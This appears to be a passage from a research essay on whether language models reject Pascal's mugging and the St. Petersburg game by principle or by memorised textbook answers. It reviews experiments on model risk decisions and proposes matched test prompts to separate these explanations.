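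The results with a $20 median are less convincing than the others. A model that values both games about equally might round to $20 for one and calculate $21 for the other, a trivial inconsistency. Rounding cannot explain the results with a $10 median, where at least 9 to 12 models offered at least $11 more for the worse game. Some of these models' answers may also have varied between runs, but there should be little variation at temperature 0.

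### Could the lower price make sense?

A player might doubt that anyone could pay the original game's largest prizes, but this would justify only a small difference in price between the two games. Suppose the organiser can pay the capped game's top prize of $1,048,576 but would go bankrupt and pay nothing if a player won more. The original game's expected value would then be $20, which is $1 less than the capped game's. If the organiser instead paid out whatever money was left, the two games would be worth the same. A player might also suspect that an offer of unlimited prizes is a fraud, but the prompt presents the game as hypothetical, with the rules as stated.

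Some theories of risk do put a lower price on the original game, because they subtract value from a gamble according to how widely its payoffs vary, and the original's payoffs vary without limit. Neugebauer reports a point the economist Thomas Epps made in 1978, that a player following such a theory would turn down the St. Petersburg game even if it were free, although it always pays at least $2. This seems a better reason to reject the theory than to pay less for the original game.

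A more sympathetic explanation is that the models used a different method for each game. According to Neugebauer, the mathematician Lacroix argued as early as 1802 that an expected value can serve as a fair price only if it exists. The sum for the original game grows without limit, so someone might price it by a rough judgment of what it usually pays, then use the expected value of $21 for the capped game. Each method is understandable, and the games were in separate prompts, so the models never had both prices to compare. But the prices still conflict, and applying one principle to both games would have prevented that.

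### What might have produced the two prices

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can make a human-like bid without dealing with risk in a human-like way. The inconsistent prices support this conclusion regardless of how the paper defines human-like behaviour. They also make it unlikely that the low bids come from principled non-fanaticism, at least in the models that offered much more for the capped game. For example, ignoring outcomes less likely than 1 in 1,024 would explain a $10 bid for the original game, but a model that did this would also bid $10 for the capped game.

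It is less clear what did produce the low bids. These models may generally maximise expected value but have learned an exception for the famous game, where they give the small price that people usually give. The results fit this explanation quite well, including the many bids at the limit in repeated play. Alternatively, memory of the puzzle may play no part. The prompt asks for a specific number of dollars, and the original game has no finite expected value to report, so a model might choose a modest round number. In the capped game the expected value is finite, so the model would give that.

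The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Huang and colleagues say they do not identify the cause, but mention training data, instruction tuning, safety policies and the prominence of the mathematics as candidates. Every version of their game keeps the coin and the doubling prizes, so every version resembles the famous original. Removing that resemblance would require a comparison that puts the same odds and prizes in an unfamiliar setting.

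Varying the limit would also help, as Neugebauer did with people. With a limit of *N* tosses, the expected value is *N* + 1 dollars, so a model that follows it should bid $11 for 10 tosses, $41 for 40 and $1,001 for 1,000. A model that ignores small probabilities should stop raising its bid at some point and offer the same amount when there is no limit. If a model instead offered $1,001 for the 1,000-toss game and $10 for the unlimited game, it would be very hard to believe that the $10 came from a principle about small probabilities. A simpler check would be to offer the model both games at the same price and see whether it picks the better one in a direct comparison.

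## Gambles that resemble no famous puzzle

If a model has only learned an exception for Pascal's mugger and the St. Petersburg game, its caution should disappear when a gamble resembles neither. Checking this requires knowing how the model treats gambles in general. Researchers have given language models many plain lotteries and bets with stated odds and no familiar story, and several recent models follow expected value closely in them. But these gambles have moderate odds, at which a fanatic and someone who rejects fanaticism make the same choices.

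### Coin tosses for a few pounds

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine chatbot models choose between a sure amount and a gamble. Some gambles could bring a gain or nothing, and the alternative was a smaller sure gain. Others could bring a loss or nothing, and the alternative was a smaller sure loss. The rest could bring a gain or a loss, and the alternative was no change. Every gamble was 50:50, and the amounts ran from £0.20 to £12. Each model went through 90 choices 30 times, with a fresh prompt for each choice.

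Many of the choices were close. When the alternative was a sure gain or loss, about half the time it was within 20% of the gamble's expected value, as in a choice between a certain £4 and a 50% chance of £10. The table shows how often each model took the gamble.

| Model | Gamble has higher expected value | Gamble has lower expected value | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
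| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

The first five models nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. So if GPT-5.2 refuses Pascal's mugger, a general tendency to avoid gambles is a poor explanation. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, turned down most gambles, good or bad, so it would probably turn down the mugger too, even if it had no particular way of handling tiny probabilities.

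When the two options had the same expected value, every model except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure one. This mild caution can't explain refusing a gamble with thousands of times the expected value of the alternative.

These gambles resemble a famous kind of experiment. Psychologists have used similar coin tosses for decades to study loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The prompt also described each model as a participant in a decision-making study, so a model that recalled how people behave in such studies should have been loss-averse. By a standard estimate, people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains, so a typical person would refuse a coin toss to win £10 or lose £5. The models' estimated weights for losses were between 0.88 and 1.59, so they don't seem to have been copying the usual human choices. They may have learned from textbooks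 to compare expected values, but they would still have to attend to a gamble's structure to apply that method to new numbers.

Changing the setting and units of the gambles made little difference in the one comparison available. Marks and Vollberg gave GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 similar choices about buying a stock before a news announcement, with gains and losses in percentages instead of pounds. Both models took the better option at least 99.9% of the time. Kimi was less reliable when the prompt included its own earlier answers, taking 73.9% of the good gambles and 26.1% of the bad ones in the original gambling task.

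Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, reworded a psychological test to make memorised answers less useful. The player sees ten boxes, split between red and blue in ratios from 6:4 to 9:1, and bets on the colour of the box that hides a coin. All five models almost always bet on the more common colour. People bet cautiously at 6:4 and raised their bets as the odds improved, whereas o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% at every split. If a bet wins or loses the amount staked, large bets at every split roughly maximise expected value.

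### Feelings that do not guide choices

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how they would feel about winning or losing each amount, on a scale from −50 to 50. When a model rated one outcome at a time, larger amounts changed its ratings very little. On the curve fitted to Kimi's ratings, winning £1 scores about 18 and winning £12 about 30.

If Kimi chose by those ratings, it would prefer a sure £1 to an even chance of £12, because half of its rating of 30 for £12 is 15, which is lower than its rating for £1. But its choices mostly followed expected value. When Kimi rated all the outcomes in one prompt, its ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The ratings did not reliably explain either model's choices better than the sums of money did.

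This matters for bounded utility, one way to avoid fanaticism. A model's output might state that saving a trillion lives would feel hardly better than saving a billion, which seems to describe a utility function close to its upper bound. On this evidence, such a statement would be a poor guide to which gambles the model accepts.

### Answering or refusing under stated penalties

Models do worse when they have to estimate the probability themselves. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google multiple-choice questions and told them the score for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In the most extreme version, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer and a refusal both scored zero.

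Refusal statewise dominates answering here, because it does just as well if the answer would have been right and better if it would have been wrong. Yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. A model certain of its answer would lose nothing by giving it, but such certainty would be hard to justify, since GPT-4o's scores imply that it got only about half of these questions right.

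The researchers then removed the questions, leaving a pure gamble among four choices. The models refused 93% to 99% of the time under the same scoring, across 100 paraphrases of the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models can reason about expected value but struggle to combine it with answering a question and judging their own confidence. But a habit of answering anything that looks like an exam question would produce much the same result.

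Splitting the work into separate prompts helped when wrong answers were heavily penalized. When a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost eight, the average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the zero that refusing every question would have scored. The split may also have weakened the exam-like cue, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

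In one printed response, the model made a mistake that could matter for Pascalian gambles. It was 95% confident, so answering had an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points. It decided not to answer because the potential loss was larger than the potential gain, and it barely considered that the loss had only a 5% chance. The same reasoning about a mugger's threat would favour paying, however unlikely the threat was. This is only one example, though, and the six models all date from 2024.

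Small models still have trouble with such decisions. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with at most 12 billion parameters. In one case, a student has passed none of his first-year courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 100/1,100, or about 9%. The models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated. They also changed their probabilities once the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence about the student was the same.

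That second fault complicates any test of fanaticism. Doubting a mugger more as his promises grow can be reasonable, but a refusal would look the same from a model that unjustifiably lowers its probability estimate merely because a payoff has appeared.

The models improved considerably when Yamin and colleagues trained them to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. A model can therefore learn a rule about expected value and apply it to unfamiliar problems, since in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings absent from the training. The break-even probabilities were all between 9% and 91%, so the results don't show what the trained models would do with a chance of one in a billion.

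### Gambling more when behind

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people depart from expected value. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) looked for this pattern in GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended reasoning).

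He wrote new scenarios, each with three options: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two. All three have an expected value of half a point. Each scenario had one version about preventing a loss and another about making a gain. The table shows how often the models, taken together, chose the certain option.

| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version |
|---|---|---|
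| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Maritime crisis | 24.2% | 54.6% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| Business merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Trade route | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

The first four scenarios fit prospect theory, since the models took more risks in the loss version. In the merger and trade scenarios the two versions made little difference, and in the career scenario the models took fewer risks in the loss version. Payne argues that this variation rules out simple memorisation of the research, because a model that had merely learned "gamble more when facing losses" should have done so in every scenario. He thinks the models have instead absorbed habits of judgment from the language people use about sport, war or careers.

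His argument counts against the idea that a model applies one memorised rule to every scenario, but it is weaker against recall in general. A model could have learned that a team behind in the last minutes should attack and that someone in a dying industry should take a secure job. It would then answer from associations with the setting, even though it had never seen these scenarios and was not reciting Kahneman and Tversky.

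Another problem is that the two versions of a scenario often differ in more than wording. In the championship game, the team is tied in the gain version and 15 points behind in the loss version, with two minutes left. Half a point for certain could win a tied game, but it is useless to a team 15 points down. GPT-4o gave this reason for its all-out attack. The largest difference in the table may therefore reflect a sensible response to the facts. Similarly, only the loss version of the career scenario mentions widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to want a guaranteed position.

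The maritime and border scenarios are better evidence of framing. Both versions describe the same occupation of disputed territory, although the loss version emphasizes more strongly that the territory belongs to the model's own state. In these scenarios too, the options had equal expected values. The results therefore show that a story can influence which of several equally good options a model picks, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a story could make a model give up a clearly better option.

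Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in mathematical symbols with no story. The models called the options equivalent in 396 of 400 runs, and the framing effect disappeared. He takes this as strong evidence that the bias comes from the language. But o3's printed answers refer to a linear value function, under which only expected value matters. If that function was part of the problem, as it appears to have been, then indifference was the correct answer. When he required a choice, both models took the certain option every time, which agrees with the preference for sure amounts in the coin-toss study.

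### Where the theories part company

None of these results can show whether a model is a fanatic. An example with three people, who can each have £4 for certain or take a gamble, illustrates why. Ann maximises expected value, however small the chance or large the prize. Ben does the same but ignores chances below one in a million. Cara gains nothing from money beyond her first £1 million. The table shows what each gamble is worth to each person.

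| Gamble | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £10 | £5 | £5 | £5 |
| 5% chance of £200 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| One-in-a-billion chance of £1 trillion | £1,000 | £0 | £0.001 |

All three take the first two gambles, but only Ann takes the third. A model that always takes gambles like the first two could be following any of these rules, so GPT-5.2's 99.2% is not evidence for one rule over another.

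Small stakes also make it hard to tell what shape a utility function has. On Daniel Bernoulli's theory, someone with £1,000 should accept a coin toss to win £10 as long as the possible loss is below about £9.90, whereas someone who maximises expected value would accept a possible loss of up to £10. The coin-toss study could hardly detect this difference.

Other studies test somewhat longer odds. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) includes a series of choices between a safer lottery and one with a 10% chance of a prize of up to 1,700. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) includes a set of bets that win up to 19 points or lose one, so the bet with the largest prize is worth taking if its chance of success is above 5%. That threshold is 50,000 times as high as a one-in-a-million chance.

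Researchers sometimes fit curves that describe how much weight a model gives to each probability, but these are an unreliable guide to extreme odds. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo gave too much weight to small chances of losses, and *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) reports that Claude overweighted small probabilities. Li and colleagues found the opposite in their five models, which treated unlikely events as less likely than they were. A model that overweights small probabilities would be more willing to take a long shot than one that underweights them. The models and tasks differed between studies. In the box game, the rarer colour never had less than a 10% chance, so extending its curve to one in a million would be little more than a guess.

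Three searches of arXiv found no study that offers models neutrally worded gambles with odds of one in a million or lower, though one may well exist elsewhere. The capped St. Petersburg game includes prizes that unlikely, but its wording is not neutral.

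## Pascal's mugging with the odds, the cost or the wording changed

Pascal's mugging has far longer odds than those gambles, but its story is almost certainly in the models' training data. Changing the odds and the story separately would show which of them a refusal depends on. Two searches of arXiv and two of the wider web found no controlled study that does this with language models. The St. Petersburg experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closest, but it keeps the gamble in its famous setting. The only evidence on the mugging itself is an informal test from a web forum.

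### From the Matrix to a dark alley

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, introduced the case in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Yet a short program can compute it. In one standard formalisation of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest program that describes it gets longer. Adding an arrow hardly lengthens the program but enormously increases the number of victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by a string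 of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still leaves, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky was mainly worried about AI. A person would laugh at the mugger, but slight differences between absurdly remote possibilities could determine every decision made by an AI built to calculate strictly. Yudkowsky would not pay the mugger himself, and writes, "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'". He also admits that he has no satisfactory solution and invites philosophers to look for one.

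*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into a promise and uses numbers that a reader can follow. In this dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Blaise Pascal double the value of his wallet tomorrow, or even ten times its value, if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines. He thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, or 20,000 livres. Pascal sensibly declines again, because he thinks the man is much less likely to produce that sum than 100 livres.

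The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal can now expect to gain 100 happy days in exchange for one. He finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

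In the best-known version of the story, Pascal pays the mugger, and a model that had learned only the plot would pay too. Refusing became the textbook answer because readers took the payment as a sign that something had gone wrong. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, people generally consider a decision procedure flawed if anyone can exploit it like this. The mugger could return every night with the same offer until Pascal had nothing left, or ask him to join a cult or help bomb a building.

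Readers of Yudkowsky's post gave more reasons to refuse. One pointed out that the mugger might kill the people even if he got the money, or spare them if he didn't. Another said that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could control him by making unfounded claims about big enough numbers. The usual reply to the first point is that people keep their word somewhat more often than chance, so paying is slightly more likely to save the victims than to get them killed. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even that slight difference is enough to favor paying.

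These reasons have different implications for other gambles. For example, the worry about being controlled applies only when somebody wants something. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* is a forum discussion of Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism. One contributor suggests that an expected-value maximiser could probably avoid the mugging with a better rule for dealing with strategic people, though he has no concrete proposal.

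The philosopher Peter Baumann objected in 2009 to a different step, in which Pascal names one probability that covers every promise the mugger might make. Pascal had been more careful about this when the offer was in livres. Someone who agrees with Baumann can refuse the mugger without taking a view on tiny probabilities in general.

### Two informal tests

A user of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's post, tried a scenario in which the model could apparently save lives without giving anything up. The model picks a number, and the user tells it that this saved that many lives, 42 in the printed example, then asks for another number. The user thought the only appropriate reply was 100, evidently the top of the range, perhaps with a remark that the story seemed dubious.

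None of the three models named in the post (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) picked 100. GPT-5.2 chose a negative number, as ChatGPT had in the Reddit post that prompted the test. When the poster asked Opus 4.5 what an AI should do in such a scenario, it recommended picking a number normally. It said that an AI that switched to 100 after an unverifiable claim about saving lives would be easier to exploit.

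That is a good reason to distrust the user but a weak reason to choose a lower number, since the user gains nothing from hearing "100". A reply to the post offers a better defence, which is that a user who plays games with people's lives may be lying about what the number does. If higher numbers actually kill people, the best number is unclear. The poster accepted this but did not see why it would be appropriate, either, to pick a number as if nothing had happened. Refusing to pick one seems more sensible.

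The post is only anecdotal evidence. It describes no repeated runs and no comparison in which the user asks for another number without mentioning lives. A model asked for a second number may pick a different one anyway, as people often do. Opus 4.5 also explained its choice only in answer to a separate question, so the explanation may be unrelated to the choice. And the scenario is not a Pascalian gamble, because nobody states any odds and the stakes are at most 100 lives. Still, the model may have a general policy of ignoring unverifiable claims about lives, which would lead it to reject Pascal's mugging even if it didn't recall the thought experiment.

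Another informal test changed a payoff in a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem. The player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that the models took only the closed box. When asked whether their answer would change if the closed box held $1,001 instead of $1 million, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched, although Gemini became much less confident.

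The change should matter in most versions of the puzzle. For someone who treats their choice as evidence of what the predictor did, taking only the closed box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. With $1,001 in the box, the predictor has to be right more than 99.95% of the time, so a model that stuck to its answer was mistaken unless the predictor was practically infallible. But asking "would your answer change?" also invites a model to defend its previous answer, so a test of the mugging should start a new conversation for every version.

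### Five versions of one offer

A set of five matched prompts would separate most of the explanations for a refusal. In each, Maria can spend $5, and the model has to say whether she should. The $5 would otherwise go to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000, so it is worth 0.001 of a life. The stranger makes a promise, as in Bostrom's dialogue, rather than a threat, which would raise the question of whether to give in to blackmail.

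- **A, the famous case.** In a dark alley, a stranger with magic powers from outside the Matrix asks Maria for $5 and promises to save 10<sup>30</sup> people. Maria's own rough estimate is that he has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of doing it.
- **B, the same numbers in an unfamiliar setting.** A vault has a code of 20 random digits. One attempt costs $5, and there will never be another. If the vault opens, its contents will save 10<sup>30</sup> people in the far future who would otherwise die.
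- **C, the famous wording with good odds.** The stranger, the alley and the powers are the same as in A, but he promises to save 100 people. Auditors have followed 10,000 people who paid him and 10,000 who refused. He saved 100 people after 100 of the payments and nobody after the refusals.
- **D, the good odds in an unfamiliar setting.** The vault has a two-digit code and contains medicine that will save 100 patients.
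- **E, the famous case for free.** The stranger makes the same promise as in A, but all he wants is for Maria to say yes.

In A and B, the expected number of lives saved is 10<sup>−20</sup> × 10<sup>30</sup>, or 10 billion. In C and D it is 0.01 × 100, or one life, which is still a thousand times as many as the $5 would save elsewhere. An expected-value maximiser who accepts the stated numbers therefore takes all five offers.

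Someone who ignores chances below 10<sup>−10</sup> gives no weight to the rewards in A and B, and so keeps the money. Someone who thinks no outcome can count for more than 10<sup>12</sup> lives also keeps it, because a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance is then worth at most 10<sup>−8</sup> of a life, which is 100,000 times less than the $5. Neither rule gives a reason to refuse C or D, where the chance is 1 in 100 and only 100 lives are at stake.

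The credence penalty lowers the probability of a claim as the claimed stakes rise, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* explains how steep it has to be. If Maria's credence falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always find a promise big enough to tempt her. If it falls at least as fast, she will refuse every larger offer once she has refused a small one. But she might accept the small one. For example, if she puts the chance that a stranger can save *N* people at 1/*N*, any promise is worth one expected life to her, and she pays the $5 every time.

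To refuse, she has to start from some doubt about strangers. Suppose she thinks a stranger who asks for $5 to save one person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing it, and she divides that chance by the number of people he promises to save. Every unverified promise then has an expected value of 0.0001 lives, a tenth of what her money could do elsewhere. In A, she would lower her rough estimate from 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−34</sup>.

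Evidence must also be able to override her penalty. Otherwise, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* observes, the penalty would imply that people today have almost no chance of doing anything about global warming, merely because so many future people would benefit. In B, the number of digits determines the chance and the prompt states the vault's contents as fact, so she has no claim to doubt and makes the attempt. In C, she would have started by assuming a one-in-a-million chance, but the auditors' records give her a much better figure.

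| Rule | A: mugger, hopeless odds | B: vault, hopeless odds | C: mugger, good odds | D: vault, good odds | E: mugger, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay | Say yes |
| Ignore chances below 10<sup>−10</sup> | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Indifferent |
| Cap utility at 10<sup>12</sup> lives | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Say yes |
| Penalise large unverified claims | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Pay | Say yes |
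| Recall the textbook answer | Refuse | No stored answer | Refuse | No stored answer | Refuse |

The literature already has long shots with no mugger in them, such as Wilkinson's choice between malaria nets and speculative physics. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* presents this choice under the name Dyson's Wager. The research is on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. This example is more natural than the vault, which may seem contrived, but a model could recognise it because philosophers have now discussed it in print. It also leaves the chance of success to be guessed, whereas the vault's 20-digit code fixes it exactly.

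*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* would fit between A and B. In this dialogue, a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger's argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it, not on magic powers. A model could still recognise Bostrom's version from the names and the dialogue form, so a refusal could reflect either recall or reasoning.

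### Why the verified mugger matters most

Suppose a model refuses the mugger in A but tries the vault in B, where the numbers are the same. The model then has no general objection to Pascalian gambles, but it may not have memorised the answer to Pascal's mugging. The credence penalty gives the same pair of answers, and it is a good principle that an agent could apply without having heard of the mugging. A maximiser who avoids manipulative strangers would also refuse A and accept B.

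Version C separates these explanations. The stranger has a good record that independent auditors have checked, so there is no inflated claim to penalise and nobody is exploiting Maria. Under every rule in the table except recall, she should pay. If a model refuses C but accepts D, the wording is the most likely reason. Refusing both would suggest a general tendency to reject gambles.

Accepting C is less conclusive, because an expected-value maximiser with a learned exception for hopeless muggers would refuse A and accept B and C, as would an agent with a credence penalty. To tell the two apart, a researcher could give the stranger the 20-digit vault and have inspectors confirm both the code and the contents. The credence penalty would then no longer apply, so an agent that relies on it would pay, while a maximiser with the learned exception would still refuse.

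If a model refuses A and B but pays in C and D, as principled non-fanaticism predicts, changing the length of the code could show which rule it follows. With 11 digits, the chance of opening the vault is 10<sup>−11</sup>, still below the threshold of 10<sup>−10</sup>, so an agent with that threshold keeps the $5. An agent with the utility cap now values the attempt at 10<sup>−11</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup>, or 10 lives, so it pays. The threshold and cap are invented, so a researcher would vary the number of digits and the number of lives to see where the model's answers change.

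The free offer in E is harder to mark than C, although it looks like the easiest question of all. An agent who treats a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance as zero has no reason to accept or refuse, so refusing would not be a mistake for that agent. A policy like the one Opus 4.5 recommended, of not letting unverifiable claims affect one's behaviour, would also lead to a refusal. Giving the free offer the odds and the audit from C would remove both justifications for refusing. Maria would then have one chance in 100 of saving 100 people by saying a word, and it is hard to think of any theory on which she should refuse.

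### Calling ordinary risks a mugging

Someone might still defend a refusal in C by saying that 1 in 100 is a small chance and that Pascal's mugging teaches us to ignore small chances. People do argue this way, and others have complained about it for years. The 2015 LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* sets aside a "bastardized version" of the mugging, in which the name covers any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* warns that people sometimes apply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the probability.

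*Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* discusses its author's earlier argument on LessWrong that even a 10% credence in insects feeling intense pain would make them the source of nearly all the expected intense pain in the world. Many readers called this a Pascal's mugging. One can doubt, for example, the 10% figure or the comparison between an insect's pain and a person's, but 10% is not a tiny probability. Someone who ignored such chances would have to consider Russian roulette safe if the revolver had enough chambers. The author suggests that anyone who dismisses a risk above about 1 in 10,000 as a mugging should reconsider.

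Even that line may let people dismiss too many risks. Pilots practise for engine failures in the simulator, although an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Astronomers look for large asteroids that could hit the Earth, though the chance of a civilisation-ending impact this century is also around one in a million or less. Few people think the pilots and astronomers are being fooled. Some of these precautions may cost more than they are worth, but showing that requires comparing the cost with the risk, and a small risk isn't enough on its own.

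This shows that a sensible threshold for ignoring small chances has to be well below one in a million, and C is 10,000 times as likely as that. It doesn't show that one should also take a chance of 10<sup>−20</sup> seriously.

A high threshold, though meant to protect against muggers, is also easy to exploit. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. Someone offers him a bet on a 20-sided die that pays him a penny on any number from 1 to 19 but loses him a fortune on a 20. He treats a 20 as impossible, so he keeps playing until he is ruined.

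An argument can be a Pascal's mugging even if the disaster it concerns is likely. Thornley (2026) gives an example in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The disaster has a 50% chance of happening, but the chance that handing over your wallet prevents it is negligible, so this is still a mugging. Thornley applies the point to people who work on AI safety. To answer the charge that they are being mugged, they have to argue that their own efforts have a reasonable chance of averting an AI catastrophe, not just that one is likely. Thornley thinks their efforts do have a reasonable chance.

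For the same reason, the auditors in C have to follow people who refused as well as people who paid. If the 100 people would sometimes have survived anyway, the stranger's record would be weak evidence of what the $5 achieves.

The misuse of the label matters for the test because models have presumably read examples of it. A model could have learned to associate "Pascal's mugging" with alleys and wizards, or with any argument that mentions a smallish probability and a large number of lives. The second association would do more harm. Suppose an engineer tells a model that a dam above a city of a million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing this year, that a failure would kill everyone in the city, and that a $50,000 repair would remove the risk. The repair would save 1,000 lives in expectation, at $50 each, so a model that warned the engineer against Pascalian reasoning would be giving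 terrible advice. A few prompts like this, with no stranger and no magic, would show how broadly a model applies the label.

### Repetition, rewording and reading the odds

Each version needs many runs. Suppose a model refuses C in 30 of 100 runs and D in 10 of 100. The gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is probably real but could be as small as about 9 points or as large as about 31. Ten runs of each version would be too few to distinguish a 20-point gap from chance.

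Small rewordings changed many answers in Himmelreich's trolley tests, so it would be better to write perhaps 20 wordings of each version and run each one several times. The wordings could vary Maria's name, the order of the two options, and whether the question is "should she pay?" or "should she keep the money?" Changing the question would show whether a model tends to answer no to either one. The analysis should treat each wording, not each run, as one observation, because otherwise a single odd sentence that produces a refusal every time could look like a general tendency. Evasive responses would need a separate category, as in the trolley tests.

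Some copies of C could replace the wizard with a street fundraiser who has the same audited record. Models may have learned to distrust strangers who ask for money, which is useful against fraud. If a model turns down the fundraiser as often as the wizard, the refusals probably come from this general distrust rather than from a memory of Pascal's mugging.

The researcher would also have to check that the model doesn't recognise the supposedly unfamiliar cases. In separate runs, the researcher could ask the model whether each prompt resembles a known puzzle. Version B might well fail this check, because a minute chance of saving an astronomical number of people is a strong clue. The vault makes the puzzle somewhat harder to recognise, since the prompt mentions a 20-digit code and leaves the model to work out the chance. But no prompt can hide the number of lives without changing the gamble.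 If a model recognises the mugging in the vault and refuses, the researcher could not tell from version B whether the refusal came from memory or from principle.

A model might also refuse because it has misread the numbers. Powers of ten are easy to confuse, so half the copies could use words instead, such as "1 in 100 quintillion" for 10<sup>−20</sup>. Researchers could also ask the model to state the chance of success, the number of lives and the cost. They should ask in separate runs, because asking for a calculation first can change the choice, as it did in some versions of the St. Petersburg game.

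One such question may not be enough. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared the probabilities that models stated in medical diagnosis tasks with the decisions they made. The stated probabilities often didn't capture everything that affected the decisions, although the gaps were small for the strongest models. A model could therefore report a 1% chance in C and still choose as though the stranger were a fraud. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses a more thorough procedure that collects 16 different outputs for each of 500 cases. Some ask for a probability as a number, on a rating scale or as a choice between ranges. Others ask for a decision, given a probability threshold, the penalty for each kind of error or the payoffs of a bet. A test of the mugging would need only a few of these, but agreement between them would make it much more likely that the model had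 taken in the odds.

A model's choices can also help show whether it refuses because it doubts the odds. In further copies of C, the stranger could have kept his promise to 1,000 of the 10,000 people who paid, then to 5,000, then to all of them. A model that doubts the auditors should become more willing to pay as the record improves. If it still tells Maria to keep her $5 when the stranger has saved 100 people every time someone paid, doubt about the odds is unlikely to be the reason.

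## What an error on an altered case shows

A model that answers an altered case as though nothing had changed may have memorised the original answer. Models get altered cases wrong in different ways, though, and memorisation explains some of these errors much better than others.

| Altered case | What changed | What stayed the same | Models | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem with dead people (cpldcpu, 2024) | The five are already dead | Trolley, lever, five against one | No list of results | Unknown |
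| Transfusion (Soffer and colleagues, 2025) | The parents consent | The child's need for blood | Seven, from 2025 or earlier | Wrong verdict |
| Riddles (Fascendini and colleagues, 2026) | The trick is gone | Most of the wording | Nine, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Wrong answer |
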